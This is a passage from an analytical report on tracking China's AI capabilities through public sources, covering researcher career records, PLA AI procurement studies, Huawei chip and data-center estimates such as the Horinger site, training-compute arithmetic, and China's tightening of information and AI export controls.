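Even if every fact in a career history is public, a file that combines them is more intrusive than any one of them. Zegart and Johnston printed the names of the 31 people who had worked on every paper and described the supposed travels of many others. Such a file can also be wrong about the person it names. If OpenAlex merged the profiles of two people with the same name, a doctor in Boston could appear in a study of China's AI program.

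Such mistakes can harm people. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, many of the high-profile indictments of Chinese researchers in the United States collapsed on further investigation. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China. The Chinese government may also restrict the travel of anyone in China whom foreigners identify as important.

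Most useful findings don't require names. A study can report that 55 percent of a team trained only in China without saying who they are. When a name matters, analysts should confirm the match with something a namesake wouldn't share, such as a personal web page or an email address on an earlier paper, and should give the person a way to correct a mistaken match.

### Verdicts on the five parts

Career records are among the best public evidence on a program's skilled people. They support the claim that DeepSeek has a stable core team and that China can train such people at home. They can't give an exact headcount. DeepSeek is also unusual in crediting so many of its staff.

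Hiring and career records reveal almost nothing about a lab's best internal model. A strong team makes a strong model more likely, but the team may lack chips, and DeepSeek's researchers had much the same credentials before and after R1.

Job advertisements can reveal where a company plans to add computing capacity a year or more before the machines start running, but they are poor evidence of how much capacity it has today.

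Hiring and career records are weak evidence of government and military use of AI. Zegart and Johnston linked 53 DeepSeek authors to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but the academy was one of 153 affiliated institutions they counted, and having studied at one of them doesn't connect a person's current work to the state. A job advertisement from a ministry or an army institute would be stronger evidence, though it would show an intention to use AI, not a working system.

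Job advertisements are better evidence of an employer's plans than anything in a paper or a released model, provided the advertisement is specific and the employer has to pay for what it describes. The Ulanqab postings justified a confident guess that DeepSeek was going to build a data center. They didn't show what it was for, since a large data center can train new models or serve existing ones to more customers.

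## Contract notices, chips and data centers

Purchases of chips, electrical equipment and AI systems can be better evidence than job advertisements because the buyer has committed money. Contract notices from China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are among the few detailed public sources on the AI systems it wants. Chips and data centers show how much computing power China has better than these notices do.

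### From a request to a working system

A military buyer publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and often sets a deadline. After choosing a supplier, it publishes an award notice that names the winner and usually the price. The supplier then has to build the system, the buyer has to test it, and soldiers have to learn to use it. Outsiders rarely see documents from these later steps.

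Projects can fail at any stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 percent of requests lead to an award, 70 percent of awards lead to a delivered system, and soldiers regularly use half of the delivered systems. Only 21 of every 100 requests would then produce a system in regular use. An analyst who counted each request as a capability would overstate the total almost fivefold.

A procurement request can be evidence that the buyer lacks something. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021) treats requests as signs of gaps the PLA wants to fill, and awards as signs of what it can do or will soon be able to do. If the PLA requests software to find submarines, for example, it may have none or be dissatisfied with what it has.

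### CSET's three studies

*Harnessed Lightning* was the first of three large CSET studies of Chinese military notices. Fedasiuk and colleagues collected 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defense companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public awards for equipment, from toilet seats to combat drones. The team searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and found 523 matches. They removed 180 false matches, such as military education contracts found by the term "learning", which was meant to find machine learning. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.

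About 35 percent of the 343 contracts were for autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 18 percent were for intelligence and surveillance. The contracts with a listed price averaged $240,000 and ranged from $1,300 for an alarm to $3 million for a system for managing drone data. CSET counted 273 suppliers, most of them private companies founded after 2010. It found only 8 percent of the suppliers on US export control or sanctions lists.

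Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to help modernize the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined award notices from 2023 and 2024 and found 2,857 AI-related awards to 1,560 organizations, 338 of which had won at least twice. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies that do not describe themselves as state-owned. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

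Eleven of the 15 most successful organizations were state-owned companies or research institutions with defense ties. If each notice had one winner, the 338 organizations won about 1,635 contracts, with nontraditional vendors averaging about three each and the others about ten.

For *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, translated them with a language model and read a large subset themselves. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. The PLA wanted tools for making and detecting deepfakes, better ways to find ships and submarines, and a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

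Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, so the PLA was probably experimenting. The team found no requests for major weapons systems, and could not tell whether any of the projects had produced something that worked.

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April–November 2020 | 2023–2024 | 2023–2024 |
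| Type of notice | Awards | Awards | Requests for proposals |
| AI-related notices | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Suppliers | 273 | 1,560 | None chosen yet |
| Average listed price | $240,000 | About $256,000 | Mostly small budgets |

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The studies in the first two columns cover periods of different lengths and different mixtures of buyers, so the eightfold difference between them does not show that AI purchases grew eightfold. The PLA's service branches made 3,726 of the 18,354 public awards in 2020, and most of the rest came from state-owned defense companies. In the later study, the PLA was usually the buyer.

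The two teams also chose their contracts differently. McFaul and colleagues started with hundreds of Chinese search terms instead of 14. They then checked each notice's title for keywords and had a small OpenAI model judge whether the purchase met their definition of AI. If the two results agreed, the team accepted them. Otherwise, a person decided.

This procedure is quick, but nobody reviews a notice that both tests misclassify in the same way. The list for titles includes words as broad as "data", "software" and "server", and the definition covers hardware that *may* enable AI, so an ordinary server for a supply depot could plausibly pass both tests. The team checked the model's work by hand on a subset of notices, which should have caught frequent errors. The 2020 study's search was too narrow instead, and its 14 terms would have missed a neural network bought under a generic project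 name.

A single dataset is a better guide to growth. McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although they give it as 16. They left out January to April because their data lacked some contracts from early 2023. The total value of the awards rose by 12.5 percent. Purchases probably increased, though the PLA may also have started to publish a larger share of them.

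A buyer may repeat a request that attracts no good bids, or advertise openly and then keep the award secret, so the 9,000 requests and 2,857 awards do not mean that about a third of requests succeeded.

In another comparison, CSET found 119 Chinese military AI contracts spread over 102 suppliers, and 300 American ones spread over 249. That is about 1.2 contracts per supplier in both countries, so a long list of small Chinese suppliers isn't good evidence that military-civil fusion has worked. The countries differed more in their use of universities, which held 14 percent of the Chinese contracts and 3 percent of the American ones.

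### How much the PLA spends on AI

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. They took the AI share of public awards and applied it to the whole equipment budget, which they put at about $86 billion:

$$0.0187 \times \$86 \text{ billion} \approx \$1.6 \text{ billion}$$

The contracts they found were worth far less. At an average of $240,000, all 343 would come to about $82 million over eight months. The calculation assumes that the typical AI contract costs as much as the typical equipment contract, and that AI makes up the same share of secret purchases as of public ones. The first assumption is doubtful because the equipment budget also pays for warships and fighter aircraft.

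The $1.6 billion figure may not be a minimum, as the team claimed, because AI's share of the money could be much smaller than its share of the contracts. The team reasoned that the most expensive AI projects are probably secret and that research budgets pay for others, which are fair reasons to expect more spending than the public contracts show. The later study found $535.5 million of awards over two years, counting only the 2,090 notices that listed a price. That total is a safer minimum for what the PLA agreed to pay, although it depends on the study's broad definition of AI.

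### Purchases that outsiders cannot see

The 2020 records allow a rare estimate of how much is missing, because they include classified notices with most of the details left out. About a quarter of the notices were confidential or secret. Only about one in eight awards was classified, compared with more than half of the "requirements", in which units state what they need. An analyst who reads only the public requirements therefore sees fewer than half of them, and probably the less sensitive ones.

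The later studies rely entirely on public notices. McFaul and colleagues warn that the notices they collected are not representative. Collecting more public notices would not remove the bias, because some contracts never appear on a public website. A company that does well on a public contract may be invited to bid privately or receive a contract without competition.

Public contract notices probably give a distorted picture of who supplies the PLA. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes such specific requests partly to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defense industry. If so, those companies will be overrepresented in the notices, while established state suppliers may get their work through classified channels. The finding that nontraditional vendors won the most contracts may therefore apply only to public awards, not to military AI as a whole.

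Ownership is also difficult to establish. McFaul and colleagues counted 439 organizations with at least two awards before they assigned subsidiaries to their parent companies, and 338 afterward. They relied on what the organizations said about themselves, and they expect many of the nontraditional vendors to have informal or hidden ties to the state.

Militaries can use some AI without buying it. A unit with its own computers can download an open-weight model for free, and a military laboratory can write its own software. Notices sometimes reveal such use indirectly, as when the PLA asked suppliers to install DeepSeek's models. Even so, a lack of contracts is weak evidence that a unit isn't using AI. The requests that Probasco and colleagues read are no longer online, so outsiders can't recheck them.

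### Chips made in China

The PLA's requests also mention advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD. That is evidence of demand, but it reveals little about how many chips China has. To estimate the national total, analysts add up the chips that Chinese companies make, buy legally from abroad and smuggle in.

Chips vary so much in speed that analysts usually convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's top speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip with half the H100's speed counts as 0.5. The unit doesn't account for memory or software, and Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the conversion probably overstates how well Huawei's chips perform.

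Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, doesn't publish a full account of its output, so Epoch AI estimated it from the company's supply of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced AI chips need this memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. Huawei finds it hard to get because China makes little of it and US export controls restrict foreign supplies. If analysts know how much memory Huawei can obtain and how much each product needs, they can estimate how many chips it can finish.

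Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, made up as follows:

| Chip | Source of memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled memory | 80,000 |

These Huawei chips equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce this year. At the extremes of Epoch AI's range, the share is at most 6 percent. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, so output would nearly double this year but remain far below Nvidia's.

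About a third of the chips in the 2026 estimate depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Nobody outside the supply chain can observe this memory directly, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up the stockpile this year. If some of it remains, this year's output will be lower than estimated and next year's higher.

Epoch AI notes that its total closely matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips. But half of Epoch AI's total, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, comes from a news report of Huawei's plans. The two figures may therefore share a source, which makes the match somewhat weaker evidence than it appears. Huawei's factories could also produce fewer chips than planned.

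Other estimates agree that Huawei is far behind Nvidia but are harder to reconcile on the size of the gap. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch AI's figures, a hundredfold increase from this year's level would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia is producing now. CFR must have started from a much smaller base for Huawei or expected enormous growth at Nvidia.

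*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's report, puts the gap between the two companies at about 25 times.

Teardowns, in which engineers buy a chip and open it up, can correct wrong assumptions about production. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the US government and private researchers took apart Ascend 910B and 910C chips, and every one contained processors made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of these processors through another company, despite sanctions. An estimate of Huawei's output based only on Chinese factories' capacity would have missed most of these chips. But a teardown doesn't reveal how many more processors are in storage.

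### Imported and smuggled chips

Legal chip imports should be the easiest part to count, because the seller has accounts and may need an export license. But companies don't always publish the numbers, and regional sales figures may reflect where the customer is based instead of where the chips end up. China's total computing power could also depend more on US licensing decisions than on the output of Chinese factories. CFR calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

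Smuggling is much harder to measure because outsiders mainly learn about the cases that investigators uncover. In November 2026, Fortune covered a $2.5 billion scandal over smuggling to China. That sum would buy 62,500 of Nvidia's B300 chips at $40,000 each, which is roughly the price Epoch AI assumes, and those chips would be equivalent to about 156,000 H100s. This is a generous upper limit because smugglers usually move complete servers, so some of the money would have paid for other parts. The estimate still suggests that a single case could equal a noticeable fraction of Huawei's yearly output.

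An analyst can treat proven smuggling cases as a minimum, but has no good way to estimate the total from them. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better enforcement. Adding up press reports risks counting the same shipment several times as it passes from one middleman to the next.

### Finding data centers on paper

Chips must be installed in a data center before they can train AI models, so analysts also look for the data centers. In the United States, a listed company's annual report to regulators describes its spending and major leases. China has fewer useful filings. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) points out that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers doesn't file an American annual report and that several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by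 a factor of 15.

Everlyn and colleagues work at SemiAnalysis and sell a database of data centers, so they benefit if customers think other estimates are poor. Their own count covers more than 1,000 Chinese facilities run by over 60 companies, with a total capacity of more than 24 gigawatts. They expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

China's data centers have more than 40 percent as much electrical capacity as those in the United States, but not necessarily 40 percent as much AI computing. The figure includes ordinary data centers that store files and run websites, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of electricity. Power supply limits how much computing a site can run, but estimating the actual amount requires knowing which chips are inside.

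### The Horinger estimate

The most detailed recent example of such a conversion concerns a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, wrote it up for Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives a dated history of each building. The method has five main steps:

1. **Measure the cooling.** Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images, analysts can estimate how much power a building was designed to handle. Cottier and Bye set aside one zone whose buildings had too few cooling towers for AI chips. Four other buildings, with dense cooling, could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
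2. **Allow for empty racks.** Epoch AI multiplied this by about 76 percent, the reported occupancy of data centers in the area, which leaves about 216 megawatts.
3. **Leave out idle buildings.** Three of the four buildings appeared to be operating, with 170 megawatts between them.
4. **Infer the chips.** Nobody can see the chips from space. Epoch AI looked at which chips Huawei was selling before each building opened and allowed four months between sale and use. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.
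5. **Convert to a common unit.** Each 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

Satellite images provided evidence that buildings were operating. In one image, several cooling fans had colored "ghosts". A satellite camera may record different colors at slightly different moments, so a moving blade appears in a different place in each color. Another image showed what looked like water vapor above a cooling tower. Both are good evidence that the cooling system was running, but weaker evidence that the building was full, since a fan may also turn during tests.

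An image from August 2026 showed little construction still going on at the fourth building, and around 23 September the local government recorded that the building had passed a completion filing. Epoch AI then allowed three months for installing servers and estimated that the building would open in December. Neither the image nor the filing could show whether the chips had arrived.

Opening dates are approximate even when the images are clear. One building showed no convincing signs of full operation on 5 March 2026 but was running by 12 May, so it could have started at any time in between. Images also don't show how full the racks are. The 76 percent figure is an average for the whole area, so Huawei's own buildings could be nearly full or half empty.

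The choice of chips in step 4 depends on Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's sales. Cottier and Bye also use those estimates to check the result, which they consider plausible partly because it would require only 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by the end of March. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's sales, both the estimate and the check could be wrong.

The analysts could also check the power estimate against the site's electrical substation and backup power, which Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* labels along with its cooling. A substation too small for 286 megawatts would cast doubt on the cooling model. A larger one would prove less, since a builder may install extra capacity for later phases.

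The estimate is too uncertain for counting chips, but it shows fairly reliably that Horinger is much smaller than the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. The share would be about 12 percent at the top of the estimated range for Horinger and 3 percent at the bottom.

The 7 percent does not apply to China as a whole. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data center regions and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is good evidence that China has no single site like Colossus 2, but national capacity also depends on how many smaller sites there are.

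### From chips to a training run

A chip count is the starting point for the hardware estimate of training compute, which in general form is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

where $n$ is the number of chips, $p$ is each chip's top speed in operations per second, $u$ is utilization (the fraction of that speed the chips achieve) and $t$ is the time in seconds. For 10,000 chips with a top speed of $10^{15}$ operations a second, running at 40 percent for 60 days,

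$$C = 10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (60 \times 86{,}400) \approx 2 \times 10^{25}$$

Outsiders rarely know these numbers so precisely. They might know only that there are 5,000 to 20,000 chips, that utilization is between 25 and 50 percent, and that the run lasted 30 to 90 days. The lowest figures give about $3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, roughly the amount DeepSeek needed for V3, and the highest give about $8 \times 10^{25}$. The ranges multiply, so the highest total is $4 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ times the lowest.

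A fourfold uncertainty about the number of chips is realistic, since the interval for Horinger is about that wide. An exact chip count would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of 24 to a factor of 6. Knowing the exact length of the run would reduce it to 8, and knowing the utilization would reduce it to 12.

The full range is somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that all three guesses could be wrong in the same direction at once. If each range is a 90 percent interval and the errors are independent, a common approximation combines them as

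$$\exp\sqrt{(\ln 4)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 3)^2} \approx 7$$

so the combined 90 percent interval spans a factor of about 7. That is enough to tell a small experiment from a frontier run, but not to rank two laboratories that own similar numbers of chips.

### Computers rented abroad

All these methods can miss computing that Chinese companies rent in other countries. A developer in Beijing can send its training data to a data center abroad, train a model on Nvidia chips there and download the result, without bringing chips into China or putting up a building in Inner Mongolia. A satellite can photograph the foreign data center, but the image won't show who the tenant is.

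In October 2026, ServerNews, a Russian trade publication, relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total chip production for the year, and about 12 times the capacity at Horinger. Adding these rentals to a national total could count the same chips twice, once for the country where they are located and once for China.

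Only the data center's owner reliably knows who is renting its computing power, and customers may rent through a subsidiary or middleman. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses this computing power unless cloud companies have to check their customers' identities. Banks already face similar rules. Without such checks, outsiders rely on leaks, court cases and what companies choose to disclose.

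Chinese models also run on computers that no Chinese company controls. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, describes how American chips and cloud services help Chinese models spread. If an American cloud company offers a Chinese open-weight model to its customers, its chips make the model available to more people without increasing what the Chinese developer could train, so those chips don't belong in an estimate of China's computing capacity.

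The balance between domestic and rented computing may soon change. The technology newsletter writer Parekh (2026) writes that in November 2026 Washington and American AI companies moved to block smuggled chips, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), published on 2 December, Rhodium Group considers both strict enforcement and a more transactional approach to China, and expects something in between. An October estimate of rented computing could therefore be badly out of date by the spring.

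### Scattered sites

Many data centers in China are too small or too ordinary to attract an analyst's attention. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) cites a count of 633 large data centers in 2023, as well as 14 national supercomputing centers and dozens of computing centers intended for AI. Buying and studying high-resolution images of every site several times a year would be expensive, so analysts concentrate on the largest.

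The omission could be serious. If 500 ordinary data centers each had a few rooms of AI chips equivalent to 1,000 H100s (another invented figure), their combined capacity would be more than six times Horinger's. Their cooling might look normal for a mixed-use building, and they might not need new construction visible in images.

Scattered chips are less useful for training a very large model, because they must constantly exchange results during training, and slow connections between cities delay these exchanges. They work well for answering users' questions, since each request can go to a different site. A survey of the biggest sites therefore indicates how large a model China could train better than it indicates how many people its companies could serve.

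### What the chips were doing

A good estimate of capacity still doesn't show what anyone trained. If the Horinger site ran at the same fraction of its top speed as DeepSeek achieved with V3, about a sixth in 8-bit arithmetic, it could in theory repeat that training run in about a day and a half. In 60 days it could train about 40 models of that size or one much larger model. It could also spend the whole time answering users' questions, and the fans would run in all of these cases.

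Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves many customers with different needs. Huawei's documents describe servers suitable for both training and running models, so even knowing the exact equipment would not show what it is used for. Demand for running models is large enough to keep such a site busy. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot alone has 345 million monthly users, according to Everlyn and colleagues.

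Capacity is more useful for testing a specific claim. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a statement by the Chinese delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If the chips were as fast as Huawei's 910C, about $0.76 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second, and ran at 30 percent of that speed, they would together perform about $10^{19}$ operations a second. If 50 billion of the parameters were active for each token and the company used 30 trillion tokens, training would require $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations by the $6ND$ approximation and take about nine days on these chips.

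Under these assumptions, Meituan would have had more than enough computing power, so its claim couldn't be dismissed for lack of chips. But keeping 50,000 chips working together without constant failures may be harder than buying them. An analyst would need the training records or a detailed account from the engineers to know whether Meituan had managed it.

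## How targets close, distort or stage public information

Meituan may have announced its training run on 50,000 Chinese chips to impress customers, to please officials who want companies to buy domestic chips, or both. It probably wasn't thinking about foreign intelligence analysts. Much public evidence is useful because people produce it for other audiences. An organization that knows foreign analysts are reading can stop publishing or tailor what it publishes to them, and either makes the remaining evidence harder to interpret.

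### Denial, deception, propaganda and sales talk

Denial means hiding true information from an observer, and deception means giving the observer misleading information. Propaganda is material that a government or party spreads to win support, whether or not it is true. Commercial exaggeration is a company's habit of describing its products to customers and investors as favorably as possible.

Propaganda, exaggeration, deception and denial can all leave an analyst with the same wrong number. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the organization would have done if no foreign government were reading. If it would have made the same claim, the claim is propaganda if meant for the public and exaggeration if meant for buyers. If it published something only because foreign analysts would read it, it was practicing deception, and if it withheld something for that reason, it was practicing denial.

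In April 2025, the American company Meta exaggerated the performance of its Llama 4 Maverick model. It entered an experimental version in LMArena, a ranking in which people vote between anonymous answers, and that version came second. The version Meta offered for download was different and later ranked far lower. Meta wanted developers' attention and would presumably have done the same if no intelligence services were watching.

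Official statistics are harder to classify. Victor (2024) recounts in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that Beijing stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate in mid-2023, after the June figure reached a record 21.3 percent. When publication resumed in January 2024 with a new method, the rate was 14.9 percent. Economists disagree about whether the new method is better or hides a problem. The intended audience was probably domestic, since Victor thinks Chinese leaders had come to see even dry reports of bad economic news as a possible trigger of discontent, but if the new figure is misleading, it could mislead foreign economists too.

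Outsiders can rarely see motives, and one act may have several. Motives are still worth considering because they suggest what other information may be false. A company that exaggerates to win customers may inflate its benchmark scores but has little reason to lie about where its offices are. A government that wants to deceive foreign analysts will try to make other evidence match the deception.

### What China has closed since 2021

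Jonah Victor, a former senior China analyst at the Department of Defense, interviewed specialists in government, universities, companies and the press for an article in the CIA's journal. Chinese leaders have often tightened controls on information and later relaxed them, but Victor argues that the current restrictions look more like a lasting trend.

China's 2021 data security law restricted the transfer of sensitive data abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, directed data providers to limit foreign access to company registrations, patents, procurement documents, academic journals and statistical yearbooks. These include several of the main sources on Chinese AI.

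Wind, a leading provider of Chinese financial data, told customers at the end of 2022 that it would restrict some business and economic data for users abroad, according to IAPP's *China's largest financial data provider restricts offshore access*. BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported in May that overseas users could not open the company registry databases of Wind or two similar services, Qichacha and Tianyancha. More than ten of these users could still use Wind's other data.

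On 1 April 2023 the journal database CNKI cut foreign universities off from some of its resources, apparently on orders from the security services. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90 percent of the scholarly work published in China. Victor notes that some access returned in 2024, but some journals on national security remained closed.

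Official Chinese websites also became less informative. From 2021, Chinese courts put only a fraction of their rulings online. MERICS, a Berlin think tank, found that ministries published 88 percent of their top-level policy documents in 2015 and 68 percent in 2022. The government also withheld its new five-year plan for science and innovation, which might have revealed some of its intentions for AI. In February 2025, the internet regulator issued further measures to control online information about the military, according to War on the Rocks.

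Analysts also lost some sources for reasons other than deliberate denial. When China's leader, Xi Jinping, reorganized the army, he abolished its seven military regions, and their newspapers closed. Those papers had covered lower-level matters that the national military press usually leaves out. Victor suspects that the concentration of power around Xi may be the most important cause of the information shortage, because fewer people take part in decisions and so fewer can write or talk about them. If that is right, reopening every closed database would restore only part of what analysts have lost.

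Victor uses the 2000s and early 2010s as a baseline, which analysts remember as the best years for open-source work on China. Restrictions during the Cultural Revolution were far harsher. Erickson (2024), in *Studying a Closing China*, recommends going back to the methods scholars used in such periods of isolation.

### Whether American studies caused the closure

In May 2023 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American research had contributed to the restrictions. According to the article, as quoted by Schneider and Zhang (2023), closing databases to foreigners was part of a broad campaign to control narratives about China. The closures "began in earnest" after reports based on public information alarmed senior officials. Schneider and Zhang write that these reports covered cooperation between civilian companies and the military, the PLA's chip purchases, and a state program for recruiting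 scientists. The China Project's *Cut off from China’s data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) names the two think tanks involved as CSET and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

The timing partly fits a link between *Harnessed Lightning* and the closures, since CSET published the study in October 2021 and the databases closed over the following 18 months. But China had already adopted the data security law that June. IAPP attributes Wind's limits to a request from the internet regulator and to data rules that took effect on 1 September 2022. Regulators also restricted statistical yearbooks, which reveal little about what the PLA buys. CSET said that it, like many other organizations and university libraries, received notice in March 2023 of changes to its CNKI access, so the measure was not aimed at CSET alone.

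The studies probably affected how quickly officials acted and which databases they chose, but some tightening would have happened anyway. The tightening was also slow in places, as the PLA was still posting notices two years after *Harnessed Lightning*, and CSET's later studies used thousands of them from 2023 and 2024.

Even a modest effect creates a dilemma, because publishing a finding may destroy its source. Victor suggests that intelligence agencies consider protecting fragile public sources as they protect secret ones, and obscuring which public sources they used. Michael Studeman, a former commander of the Office of Naval Intelligence, wants the government to publicize harmful Chinese activities more quickly. Victor replies that officials should weigh the benefit of each release against the access they might lose.

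Concealing sources also prevents readers from catching mistakes, such as an error in the translation of a tender. Saving a copy before publishing is a precaution with fewer drawbacks. CSET's translation *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) links to archived copies of the Chinese text. An archive preserves old documents but can't supply new ones. Even without publication, a target could learn what analysts read from search logs like those at risk in the breach of November 2026.

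### Restrictions on AI researchers and models

Since 2025 Chinese authorities have also restricted AI researchers and companies directly. Early that year they told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025). The authorities feared that travelers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips.

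By May 2026, some AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any trip abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that employers were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

Since July, China has restricted sending technical staff abroad or giving technical guidance there in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* reports that since 15 September, officials have also been able to stop citizens from leaving the country for breaking technology-export rules in a way that may endanger national security.

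Travel limits reduce what foreigners can learn from conversations at conferences. They also make career records harder to interpret, because a low rate of moves abroad is weaker evidence that researchers want to stay if their company holds their passports.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that the ban would cover core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data, as well as AI agents designed for defense. The restrictions could apply to models with at least 2 trillion parameters, such as Kimi K3.

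Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays two more thresholds from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster: capability in the global top ten, and training compute above $10^{26}$ operations, about 30 times what DeepSeek needed for V3. The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ.

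The draft leaves the most useful channels open. It would not cover access to a model through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or technology already public through papers or open releases, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Open-source releases would get simplified licenses, which Yuyuan Tantian described as nearly automatic.

But companies already have to register certain transfers, which, according to the account, is meant to give officials advance notice of what companies want to export. Officials could use that notice to delay a release, so a long gap between a laboratory's models may come to reflect a decision in Beijing as well as the pace of research.

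Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, which suggests that each has technology on the list. The list covers 23 technologies, so registration is weak evidence that either company has trained a model above one of the thresholds.

### Can closure defeat open-source tracking?

A pessimist could argue that China will soon be able to hide its AI program from open-source analysts altogether. The argument needs three premises:

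1. The target can tell which data are revealing.
2. It can afford to hide them.
3. Once they are hidden, no other trace gives the same information.

Officials can recognize a revealing document after a foreign study has used it much more easily than they can predict which documents will be revealing. What a document reveals depends on what other information the reader has. DeepSeek's recruiters needed people to run a data center in Ulanqab and may not have thought of their advertisement as a disclosure about computing capacity. The Chinese government can close whole categories of data instead of judging each document, as it did with the company registries. That requires less foresight, but it inconveniences foreign banks and business partners that Chinese companies would like to keep.

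How much a target can keep secret depends on what it needs from outsiders. An AI company has to tell job applicants what the work is and usually where it is based. To sell a model abroad, the company must let strangers use it, and anyone who can use a model can test it. Developers also prefer models they can download or at least read about in detail.

Restrictions on staff also have a downside. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) quotes Damien Ma, the director of Carnegie China, as saying that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent.

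Chinese AI companies have less financial reason to be open than they used to. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, officials told leading AI companies, including Moonshot and ByteDance, to refuse American capital without clearance. Stan mentions a report that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from two Chinese companies, Tencent and CATL. A company that raises enough money at home has no American investors to inform, although it would still have to publish accounts if it listed on a stock market.

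Secrecy may also hurt the Chinese government. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) argues that closing off data raises the risk of miscalculation and conflict. CNAS is not a neutral judge, because it lost sources it had been using, but the point is reasonable. Rivals who can't see a program may assume the worst and impose tighter chip controls than they otherwise would.

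Secrecy harms the PLA much less than it harms AI companies, because the PLA doesn't sell models or try to attract developers. It could send its requests for proposals to an approved list of companies instead of publishing them, though it would lose some bidders.

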